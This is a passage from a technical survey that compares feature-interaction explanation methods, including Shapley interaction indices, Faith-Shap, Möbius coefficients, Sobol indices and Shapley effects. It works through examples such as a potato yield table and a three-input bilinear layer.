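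*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) restores efficiency with n-Shapley values, which shapiq calls k-SII. They keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups in the explanation and correct the scores of smaller groups for double counting. If the largest groups are pairs, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of both its features. "Not" then gets 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5, "bad" gets −0.25 − 1.75 = −2, and the pair keeps 3.5, for a total of 1. Raising the maximum group size from n − 1 to n adds to the score of each smaller group S the sum of the Shapley interaction indices of all groups of n features that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index n − |S| (B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, and so on).

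The Shapley–Taylor index satisfies efficiency through a distribution axiom. If an AND involves more features than the explanation's maximum order k, its whole effect is divided equally among its groups of exactly k features. A smaller group S therefore gets only its own coefficient, m(S). A group of k features gets Σ m(T)/C(|T|, k), summed over every T that contains it, where C(|T|, k) is the number of groups of k features in T. The index is named after the Taylor series, whose lower-order terms depend only on the function's behaviour at a starting point. Here that point is the input with every feature removed.

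Tsai and colleagues replace the extra axiom with a fitting criterion. They choose scores E(T), for groups up to the maximum order, that minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets S and the inner sum over the scored groups inside S. In other words, adding up the scores within any subset should come as close as possible to the model's output on that subset. The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1/(C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)) for n features, so subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full count most. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. When the explanation contains only single features, this regression gives the Shapley value, which is why Tsai and colleagues regard their index, Faith-Shap, as its natural extension. They prove that no other index obtained from a weighted regression of this kind satisfies all four axioms.

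With pairs as the largest groups, each index is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. Working out the general formulas for this case gives the following weights, where t is the number of features in T:

| Index | Weight of m(T) in the score of a feature in T | Weight of m(T) in the score of a pair in T |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) |
| k-SII | 1 if t = 1, otherwise 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) |
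| Shapley–Taylor | 1 if t = 1, otherwise 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | 2(2 − t)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) |

The three efficient indices agree when t is 1 or 2, so they differ only in how they share out effects of three or more features.

Those differences can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people and a task that needs at least two of them. A team of two or more earns 1 for each member and loses p for each pair of members, because some pairs cooperate badly. When p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to calculate the team's earnings. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody earns anything alone. It then divides the full team's 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1. When p = 0.2, the full team earns 11 − 11 = 0 and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, even though a team of five earns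 3.

Tsai and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer Faith-Shap, which is clearly the better summary for predicting what most teams earn. But two people starting with no team do have a positive interaction, of 2 − p, because neither can begin without the other. The negative interactions appear once a team exists. Both scores follow correctly from the same value function, so a statement that two features "interact negatively" is incomplete without the name of the index.

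### Estimating the scores

Calculating the scores exactly generally requires the model's output on all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, so researchers have to estimate them when there are more than a few dozen features. Thies and colleagues sample some subsets, train a set of decision trees to predict the model's output on them, and calculate the trees' interaction scores exactly. They can then use the remaining prediction errors to estimate how far the trees' scores are from the model's. Across 54 datasets, this method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than the two leading alternatives.

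The correction step improves the scores of single features but can worsen those of larger groups, because its variance grows quickly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Without it, the scores describe interactions in the trees, and they describe the original model only as well as the trees approximate it.

### When the scores recover a model's parts

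Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the efficient indices agree on a large class of models, the additive models of order n. Such a model is a sum of functions that each depend on at most n features. At order one, it is a sum of curves, one for each feature. At order two, it may also contain functions of pairs, so a single bilinear layer is a model of this kind. The k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order n all recover the model's parts, with each feature group's score equal to its Möbius coefficient.

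If one part of the model depends only on x₁ and x₂, it still depends only on them after marginal replacement averages over the background values, so it adds nothing to any Möbius coefficient that involves a third feature. In a model of order n, the coefficients for groups larger than n are therefore zero. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) notes that Grabisch studied value functions with this property, which game theorists call k-additive. The indices then have no larger coefficients to divide differently. Only the rows for t = 1 and t = 2 in the table above would matter, and the efficient indices match in those rows.

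The result holds for marginal replacement even when features are correlated. For conditional replacement, Bordt and von Luxburg show that it holds only when the features are independent. They also used KernelSHAP, a standard program, to estimate Shapley values for a trained model that was a sum of single-feature curves. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

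This is good evidence that the scores can reveal a function's structure, but only up to the chosen order. If a model has interactions of a higher order than the explanation covers, many different functions share the same scores. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

The recovered structure can also be far more complicated than the procedure behind it. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the interactions in several kinds of classifier and found very high-order interactions in the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Yet its procedure is simple. It finds the training examples most similar to an input and predicts from their labels, so a person can justify any prediction by listing those examples.

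### The claim that networks encode sparse interactions

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the strongest claim for these scores. It works mostly with the Möbius coefficients themselves, which describe the value function without compressing it to a chosen order. Ren, Li and colleagues give the example "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together push a language model towards the meaning "calm down".

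For an input with n features, the 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients reproduce the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. Nearly all are close to zero, and for most networks that Ren, Li and colleagues tested, 10 to 100 coefficients were enough to approximate the outputs. They conclude from these two results that their explanation "encodes the same logic" as the network. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), the group's latest statement of the claim, proposes treating such interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns, which belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons or circuits.

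### Exact reproduction holds for any function

The first part of the argument is true of every function, whether or not a network computes it. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S gives

Σ m(T) = Σ Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) v(U),

where T runs over the subsets of S and U over the subsets of T. Each v(U) appears once for every set T that contains U and lies inside S, and its sign alternates with the size of T. If U is smaller than S, exactly half of those appearances are positive and half are negative, so they cancel. Only v(S) is left.

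This calculation does not depend on where v came from. Someone could write 1,024 random numbers in a table, label the rows with the subsets of ten features, and calculate Möbius coefficients that reproduce every row. The coefficients would not be evidence that the table encodes ten-word phrases. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the stronger result that every way of splitting a function into parts, one for each subset of features, gives the Möbius coefficients of some value function. Different rules for removing features can therefore produce different splits that are all exact.

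The group raises this objection itself in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), warning that the coefficients might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the right total. Li and Zhang reply that this guarantee doesn't make the coefficients few, or similar from one input to the next.

### The reply from sparsity

A table of random outputs does not have sparse coefficients. The coefficient of a group S is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^|S| outputs, so independent noise in the outputs accumulates, and coefficients for large groups tend to be large. If a few dozen coefficients reproduce a network's outputs, the network's function has structure that a random table lacks.

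#### What the proof assumes

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which sparsity must occur. Let ū(m) be the network's output averaged over all ways of keeping m features and masking the rest, measured from the output with everything masked. They assume that:

1. no interaction has an order above some limit M;
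2. ū(m) never falls as m increases, so the network on average becomes more confident when it receives more of the input;
3. ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p times ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m, for some positive constant p, so confidence does not collapse under masking.

The proof works with these averages. If someone keeps m of n features at random, a particular group of k features survives intact with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). Writing A(k) for the sum of all coefficients of order k, the average output is therefore

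ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k), summed over k.

Limits on how the averages change therefore limit the totals A(k). Ren, Gao and colleagues show that each total grows no faster than about n^(p + δ), where δ is a correction that the theorem also bounds. The number of possible groups of k features grows roughly as n^k, which is much faster once k is larger than p + δ. Only a small fraction of those groups can then have large coefficients.

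That last step fails if large positive and negative coefficients cancel, because many of them could then add up to a small total. The bound on the number of large interactions therefore has the share that remains after cancellation in its denominator, and the theorem does not show that this share is large. Zhang and colleagues later found that it exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of the inputs to image classifiers, so severe cancellation seems uncommon.

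Ren, Gao and colleagues checked their assumptions on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words in each as the features. They counted an interaction as large if it was more than 5% of the largest one for that sentence. Out of 1,024 possible interactions, they found:

| Language model | Sentences that satisfy assumption 2 | Large interactions (average) | Bound from the theorem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
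| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The estimated p was around 0.9 to 1.5. With M set to 9, the first assumption excluded only the interaction of all ten words, so it had little effect here. The bound alone is not very restrictive at this size, since it allows up to 29% of all interactions to be large. The measured counts are better evidence. Sentences that violated the second assumption had more large interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible.

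#### Simple rules with many coefficients

Sparsity also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the function. Ren, Gao and colleagues describe a network that recognises sky if at least one of several image patches is blue. This OR is a simple rule, but an OR over ten patches has 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients, each 1 or −1, when written as ANDs. The same happens with a network that decides whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The number of nonzero Möbius coefficients therefore measures how compactly ANDs describe a function, not how simple the function is.

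Zhang and colleagues handle the first case by adding OR interactions, which take effect when at least one feature in the group is present. They tested image classifiers, language models and a 3D shape classifier, with nine or ten features per input. The average number of large interactions ranged from 10 to 79 across models, out of about 2,000 for most models. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs on masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of large interactions was similar in small and large models.

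These results are impressive, but some of the sparsity comes from the method. Ten features give 1,024 outputs to match and about twice as many AND and OR scores, so many different sets of scores reproduce the outputs exactly. Li and Zhang say they separate out OR interactions to make the explanation sparser. Ren, Li and colleagues also adjust the baseline values for this purpose, and acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network.

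A newer proof by Zhang and colleagues drops the limit on order. It assumes that the average output rises smoothly with the number of features kept. The proof uses only the sequence of average outputs, not the network's architecture or weights. This makes the result very general, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may extend to other kinds of black-box system, but it also means that the proof doesn't show how the network computes its outputs.

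#### Whether the same interactions recur

Li and Zhang reasoned that if interactions were only a by-product of the algebra, they would probably change from one input to the next. For each of several tasks, they listed the interactions that were most often large across inputs of one category. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the large interactions in a typical input. A large interaction also tended to push in the same direction each time it appeared. This consistency averaged above 80% on a scale that starts at 50%.

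They then compared networks trained separately on the same task. Between 50% and 95% of the large interactions in one network were also large in the other, and stronger interactions were more likely to recur. For sets of interactions drawn at random, the overlap was below 5%. But random sets contain mostly medium-sized groups, while strong interactions in networks tend to involve small ones, and that shared tendency alone could make two networks overlap more than random sets do. A baseline with the same mix of group sizes would be a harder test.

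Experiments that corrupt the training data give more convincing evidence. When Li and Zhang mislabelled some of the training examples, the interactions became less consistent across inputs, and adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. In another experiment, they coloured images so that colour alone revealed the answer, and the networks' interactions between image regions became much weaker. The algebra was the same in every case, so these changes must come from what the networks had learned.

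Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be a more fundamental part of what a network represents than individual neurons, because interactions carry over between networks and individual neurons do not. However, if networks with different internal workings share an interaction, it most likely comes from the task or its data, in which case it reveals little about the steps that either network takes.

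Not all interactions recur when the same architecture is trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on the test data and checked which of the first network's interactions also appeared in it. More than 70% of the total effect of single features came from ones that appeared in both networks, compared with only 33% for six-feature interactions. The larger interactions are real parts of the trained function, but most of their effect seems to be specific to that network's training data.

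## The case for Sobol indices

Advocates of Sobol indices measure an interaction's importance by the share of the output's variance that it accounts for over the inputs a model is likely to receive. A product term can have a large coefficient in the weights and still hardly affect the output, because one of its features barely varies. A joint effect can also determine one prediction and be irrelevant to nearly all others. The share of variance depends on the distribution of inputs, so that distribution has to be specified.

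The position comes from science and engineering, where the model is often a slow simulator. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, gives examples such as programs that compute the lift of an aircraft wing or the effects of a plan to eradicate malaria. Usually nobody has a formula for such a function, only code. Identifying unimportant inputs is useful because engineers can fix those at typical values and study the rest. In a flood model with eight uncertain inputs, the river's maximum flow played a part in 48% of the variance in cost, and the river's width in only 0.02%.

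### From a table to a function

The method extends Fisher's analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which he applied to potato trials in 1923. Owen illustrates it with invented yields, in kilograms:

| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 |
| Fertiliser 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 |
| Fertiliser 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 |

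The average yield is 123.0. Plots with fertiliser 3 average 19.4 more than that, and plots with variety 2 average 5.4 more. Adding these two effects to the average predicts 147.8 for the plot that has both, but its yield is 160.9. The remaining 13.1 is the interaction.

Squaring each kind of effect and averaging over the twelve plots gives 195.4 for fertiliser, 129.3 for variety and 80.7 for their interaction. These add up to 405.4, the variance of the yields, so fertiliser alone accounts for 48% of the variance, variety alone for 32%, and the interaction for 20%. These percentages are the table's Sobol indices if all twelve combinations are equally likely.

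Functional ANOVA does the same for a function of any number of features. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition in 1948, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol obtained it by a different route in 1969. Let the features X₁, X₂ and so on be independent, and write E for an average over their distribution. The components are

f_∅ = E[f(X)]

f_i(x_i) = E[f(X) | X_i = x_i] − f_∅

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f(X) | X_i = x_i, X_j = x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f_∅

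and so on for larger groups. Each component is the average output when the group's features are held fixed, minus the components of all smaller groups inside it. Adding up every component gives back f.

Functional ANOVA components are also computed by inclusion–exclusion. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) points out that a component's value at a particular input is the Möbius coefficient for that input under marginal replacement. Functional ANOVA and Shapley interaction scores can therefore start from the same values but summarise them differently.

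### Why the shares sum to one

Every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features. For a pair, average f_ij over X_j while x_i stays fixed. Because the features are independent, the first term becomes E[f(X) | X_i = x_i], which equals f_∅ + f_i(x_i). The component f_j averages to zero, so the total is

f_∅ + f_i(x_i) − f_i(x_i) − 0 − f_∅ = 0.

The same argument works for triples once it holds for pairs, and so on upwards.

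Now multiply two different components. At least one feature belongs to only one of them. Averaging over that feature first leaves the other component unchanged, as a constant factor, and turns the product into zero. Mathematicians call such components orthogonal. It means that they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances:

Var(f) = Σ σ²(u),

where σ²(u) is the variance of the component for group u, and the sum runs over every nonempty group. The Sobol index of a group is S(u) = σ²(u)/Var(f), and dividing the equation by Var(f) shows that the indices sum to one. If the features are correlated, the averaging step fails and covariances between components enter the total.

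A first-order index, S(i), is the share of variance due to one feature alone, and a pairwise index, S(i, j), is the share due to the interaction of two. A feature's total index is the sum of the indices of all groups that contain it. In the potato table, the total index of fertiliser is 48% + 20% = 68%. The total index is also the share of variance that would remain, on average, with every other feature fixed.

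Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, notes that neither kind of single-feature index sums to one. First-order indices leave out interactions, so they add up to at most one. Total indices count a pairwise interaction twice and a three-way interaction three times, so they add up to at least one. The amount above one is an upper limit on the share of variance due to interactions. In the flood model, the total indices for cost add up to about 1.18, so interactions account for at most about 18% of the variance.

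Owen gives the example of the function 1/(1 + Σ xⱼ/j!), with 500 features that each vary between 0 and 1. Because the sum is in the denominator, all 500 features interact. Yet the total indices add up to about 1.005, so the interactions together account for roughly 0.5% of the variance at most. Someone predicting the function over this range could ignore the interactions, although a list of the nonzero ones would be enormous.

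### The same function under two distributions

The choice of distribution can change the ranking completely. The film-review scores from the first section follow the formula −0.5n − 2b + 3.5nb, where n is 1 if the sentence contains "not", b is 1 if it contains "bad", and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the two words occur independently. Their Sobol indices then depend on how often each occurs:

| | "not" alone | "bad" alone | interaction |
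|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in half of sentences | 33% | 1% | 65% |
| "not" in 10%, "bad" in 2% | 18% | 58% | 24% |

The model is identical in both rows. When "not" is common, it reverses the effect of "bad" so often that "bad" has almost no effect on average. When "not" is rare, "bad" usually lowers the score, and its own share becomes the largest. Advocates of Sobol indices accept that the shares depend on the input distribution, since they want to know what matters for a particular population of inputs.

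### Estimating the indices from paired samples

The definitions contain averages inside variances, which would take a lot of computation to calculate directly. Sobol found a shortcut, now known as pick-freeze. It draws two independent inputs, x and z, and builds a hybrid that takes the features in a group u from x and the rest from z. It then runs the model on x and on the hybrid, and repeats this with many draws of x and z. Since x and the hybrid share only the features in u, the covariance of their outputs is the variance explained by that group, including the smaller groups inside it. For a group of two features, subtracting the variance due to each feature alone leaves the variance due to their interaction.

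The total index comes from a similar calculation, using pairs of runs that differ only in feature i. It is half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by the variance of the output. With d features and N pairs of inputs, N(d + 2) runs are enough to estimate all first-order and total indices. But the number of groups of features doubles with each added feature, so estimating a separate index for every group soon becomes impractical.

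A more direct estimator for pairs uses the second difference, calculated from two random values of each feature with the other features held at random values. The average square of this difference, divided by four, is the variance due to the pair and to every larger group that contains it, which Owen calls superset importance. It is zero only if the two features never interact anywhere in the distribution, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The estimate also can't be negative, whereas estimates that subtract one noisy variance from another can be.

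All these methods require running the model on chosen inputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) addresses cases where only an existing set of runs is available. First-order indices are feasible in those cases, but total indices need far more samples in practice. An existing dataset is therefore much better for estimating single-feature effects than interactions.

### Masks as inputs

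The derivation needs independent features, and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by treating a mask as the input instead of the pixels. The method divides an image into an 11 × 11 grid and gives each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1. A region stays as it is at 1, changes to a baseline colour at 0, and fades partway to that colour at values in between. The image stays fixed, so the classifier's score becomes a function of the 121 mask values.

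The researchers choose the mask values, so they can make the values independent, and the decomposition holds exactly. But the variance is now over faded versions of one image, many of which are unlike anything in the training data. The indices measure how the classifier responds to these images, which may differ from how it responds to ordinary photographs.

Fel and colleagues used 32 pairs of masks, which takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs, and displayed each region's total index as a heat map. Comparing a region's total index with its first-order index shows whether it matters mainly through interactions. In a picture of a lynx, for instance, the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was also visible. A total index adds up all of a region's interactions, so the map shows that a region interacts but not which other regions it interacts with.

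#### The 2021 tests

Fel and colleagues tested the maps on four image classifiers that were standard at the time. In one test, they replaced pixels with grey, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On all four, the Sobol maps did better than RISE, a leading method that also used random masks, and they needed about half as many model runs. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients, did better than the Sobol maps on three of the four.

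The results for text were weaker. On film reviews, the simplest method, which removes one word at a time, found the words that mattered to a BERT classifier more reliably than the standard Sobol method did, scoring 0.531 against 0.662, where lower is better. Fel and colleagues traced this to the masks, which removed half of the words on average and therefore often destroyed the evidence for the prediction. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the Sobol method scored 0.527. The classifier had not changed, so the improvement came from sampling inputs closer to the original reviews.

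#### Later uses

Later researchers have tried to make the altered images more realistic. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) studies a model that detects faked faces. It argues that when blurring part of a face changes the detector's output, nobody can tell whether the detector lost important evidence or reacted to an unfamiliar kind of image. For each fake, the researchers made a nearly identical copy that the detector classified as real, and filled masked regions from that copy instead of blurring them.

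To test the resulting maps, they attacked the three image segments that each map ranked highest, then measured the detector's accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means the map found segments that mattered more to the detector. Accuracy after the attack was lower with the new masks than with the old ones for three of the four kinds of fake, including one where it was 15% instead of 31%. For the fourth kind, it was higher, at 56% instead of 51%. The test used the same attack technique that had produced the copies, which may have favoured the new masks.

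Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, chose inputs that vary in real factories. They examined a model that checks brand emblems on BMW cars, and photographed an emblem 100 times while changing its rotation and the brightness of the light. Fitting a polynomial to the model's outputs gave these Sobol indices:

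| Brightness alone | Rotation alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.229 | 0.368 | 0.403 |

The interaction accounted for the largest share of the variation, so testing lighting and rotation separately would have missed much of it. This study avoids the main weakness of masks, because the inputs are independent and every image is a real photograph. It explains the model's sensitivity to two conditions but does not identify which parts of the emblem the model relies on.

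Fel later became more doubtful about heat maps. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), he reports that attribution methods, including the Sobol maps, helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that a heat map shows which regions of an image a model relies on, but not which features it detects in them.

### How Sobol indices differ from Shapley scores

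A Shapley interaction score usually explains one prediction and can be positive or negative, while a Sobol index usually describes a whole distribution and is never negative. The two are simply related when features are independent, because the variance due to a group of features is then the average, over all inputs, of the group's squared Möbius coefficient under marginal replacement.

Squaring prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and vary symmetrically around zero. The pair's coefficient is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half, so its average is zero. Its Sobol index is 1, because the interaction accounts for all the variance. But the index alone does not show whether the two features raise or lower the output for a particular input.

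Averaging also hides rare cases. In the second row of the film-review table, "not" and "bad" occur together in one sentence out of 500. In that sentence, their joint effect is about 3.1 points under marginal replacement and largely determines the score, although the interaction accounts for only 24% of the variance overall. An engineer worried about a rare failure would also need the local score. Palar and colleagues recommend using global indices to find the dominant variables and local attributions to examine critical failures.

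Sobol indices can also show when local methods will disagree. Some local methods give a feature only its separate effect, while others add the full value of every interaction it takes part in. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that if features are independent, the average squared difference between these two kinds of score, summed over features, equals the summed difference between total and first-order variances. If that sum is small, the choice between the two kinds of method hardly matters for most inputs.

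### Shapley effects

In 2014 Owen combined the two approaches by applying the Shapley value to variance. The value of a set of features is the variance they explain together, v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]), where X_S stands for the features in S. For independent features, the Möbius coefficients of this value function are the variances σ²(u), so feature i receives

φ(i) = Σ σ²(u)/|u|, summed over every group u that contains i.

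*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* introduced the name "Shapley effects" for these quantities. A feature's Shapley effect is the variance of its own component plus an equal share of the variance from each interaction it is part of. In the potato table, the effect is 48% + 10% = 58% for fertiliser and 32% + 10% = 42% for variety. A feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, and the effects of all features add up to the total variance.

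Goda's algorithm estimates all the effects with (d + 1)N runs. It starts from one random input and replaces its features one at a time, in random order, with those of a second random input. Each replacement gives an estimate for the feature that changed, and the run after one replacement is also the run before the next.

Averaging the squares of ordinary Shapley values does not give Shapley effects. An ordinary Shapley value includes half of a pair's joint effect, and squaring that half gives each feature only a quarter of the pair's variance. In the potato table, fertiliser would get 53% and variety 37%, and 10% of the variance would be missing. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) gives a correct method. For each input, the value function is the square of how far fixing a set of features moves the expected output from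 its overall average. Averaging the resulting Shapley values over all inputs gives the Shapley effects.

Shapley effects rank single features, so they don't show how much of a feature's importance comes from interactions. In *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, Rabitti and Borgonovo extend them to groups of features by applying the Shapley interaction index to explained variance. For independent features, a pair's score is the variance from its own interaction plus part of the variance from every larger interaction that contains the pair. None of these terms can be negative, so two words that strengthen each other can get the same score as two words that cancel each other out.

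## One bilinear layer worked through: where weights and scores agree

Weight reading, Shapley interaction scores and Sobol indices all apply to a bilinear layer, so a small layer is enough to compare them. Take one unit with three inputs and no biases:

f = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₃) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃.

The first feature appears in both brackets, so its square contributes to the output. The other two affect the output only through products with other features.

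### The coefficients in the weights

The unit's weight rows are w = (1, 1, 0) and v = (1, 0, 2). Multiplying them out as wvᵀ and averaging each entry with its mirror image gives the interaction matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each product's coefficient is twice its off-diagonal entry, which gives 1 for x₁x₂, 2 for x₁x₃ and 2 for x₂x₃. These coefficients are also the function's mixed second derivatives. For example, raising x₃ by 1 raises the slope of f with respect to x₂ by 2 at every input.

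### Shapley interaction scores from eight outputs

Now treat the unit as a black box and explain its output at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The value function has eight entries:

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The Möbius coefficients of the pairs and the triple are

m(1,2) = 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1

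m(1,3) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2

m(2,3) = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2

m(1,2,3) = 6 − 2 − 3 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

The pair values match the weights. The four Shapley interaction indices differ on pairs only in how they share out effects of three or more features. This unit has no such effects, so all four return 1, 2 and 2.

The second difference gives the same answer even when the third feature is present. For x₁ and x₂, it is 6 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 1. Fumagalli and colleagues call this difference the full interaction effect because it includes every larger group's coefficient at full weight.

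The agreement covers only the pairs. For single features, the three efficient indices give 1, 0 and 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives the ordinary Shapley values, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.

### Moving the baseline

If the baseline is (1, 1, 1) instead, it equals the input. All eight outputs are then 6, and every interaction score is zero, although no weight has changed. The second difference of a product xᵢxⱼ is (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ), where b is the baseline. A nonzero baseline moves the rest of the product into a constant and single-feature terms:

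xᵢxⱼ = bᵢbⱼ + bⱼ(xᵢ − bᵢ) + bᵢ(xⱼ − bⱼ) + (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ).

A pair with coefficient c therefore has the score c(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ).

At the input (1, 1, 1), four baselines give these scores:

| Baseline | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | ¼ | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The last row has two negative scores even though all the coefficients are positive. Both scores are correct for that baseline. Going from baseline to input lowers x₁ from 2 to 1, which halves the increase x₂ produces when x₃ is 0.

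The model determines which pairs can interact, but the size and sign of a score also depend on the baseline. A pair with a zero coefficient scores zero for every baseline, while a pair with a nonzero coefficient scores zero only if at least one of its features equals its baseline value. This fits Oh's finding that k-SII picked out every interacting pair when applied to known functions.

Dividing a pair's score by (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) also removes the dependence on the baseline here and recovers the pair's coefficient, as long as neither difference is zero. In the last row, −1 divided by (1 − 2)(1 − 0) is 1. Four well-chosen queries therefore give the same coefficient for a pair as the weights do.

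Interaction scores can miss an interaction when a feature is at its baseline value. *Distributing Synergy Functions*, by Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn, reports that the first baseline proposed for images was a black image. With that baseline, a black pixel scores zero with every other pixel, even if the classifier relies on that part of the image being dark. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret a feature at its baseline as absent, and warn that some models may have no input that represents absence. Baseline methods may suit such models poorly.

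### Sobol indices and the mean of the inputs

Functional ANOVA uses a distribution as its reference instead of a single point. For independent features with means μᵢ and μⱼ, averaging xᵢxⱼ over xⱼ gives μⱼxᵢ, averaging over xᵢ gives μᵢxⱼ, and averaging over both gives μᵢμⱼ. The pair component of cxᵢxⱼ is therefore

c(xᵢxⱼ − μⱼxᵢ − μᵢxⱼ + μᵢμⱼ) = c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ).

This is the baseline formula with the means in place of the baseline. Because the features are independent, the variance of this component is c²σᵢ²σⱼ², where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the features' variances. If every feature has variance 1, the three interactions have variances 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 9 whatever the means are.

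The single-feature variances do depend on the means. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, the only single-feature component comes from x₁². The average of x₁⁴ is 3 and the average of x₁² is 1, so the variance of x₁² is 3 − 1² = 2. The total variance is 11, and interactions account for 9/11 of it, or 82%.

With mean 1, write each feature as 1 + dᵢ, where dᵢ has mean 0:

f = (2 + d₁ + d₂)(3 + d₁ + 2d₃)

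= 6 + (5d₁ + d₁²) + 3d₂ + 4d₃ + d₁d₂ + 2d₁d₃ + 2d₂d₃.

The component of x₁ has variance 25 + 2 = 27, because d₁ and d₁² are uncorrelated. The variances for x₂ and x₃ are 9 and 16. Interactions now account for only 9/61 of the total, or 15%:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with mean 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Variance with mean 1 | 27 | 9 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 61 |

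Changing the mean from 0 to 1 also changes which feature looks most important. If we count every component that a feature takes part in, x₃ comes first when the mean is 0, with 8 out of 11 against 7 for x₁. When the mean is 1, x₁ comes first, with 32 out of 61 against 24 for x₃.

The spread of the inputs has a similar effect. If the mean stays at 1 and every feature has standard deviation s, the interactions' share is

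9s⁴ / (50s² + 11s⁴) = 9s² / (50 + 11s²).

This is 0.2% for s = 0.1 and 78% for s = 10. In the narrow range, an additive approximation predicts the layer's output almost perfectly, so the small Sobol indices are accurate for that range, but they would be a poor guide to inputs far outside it.

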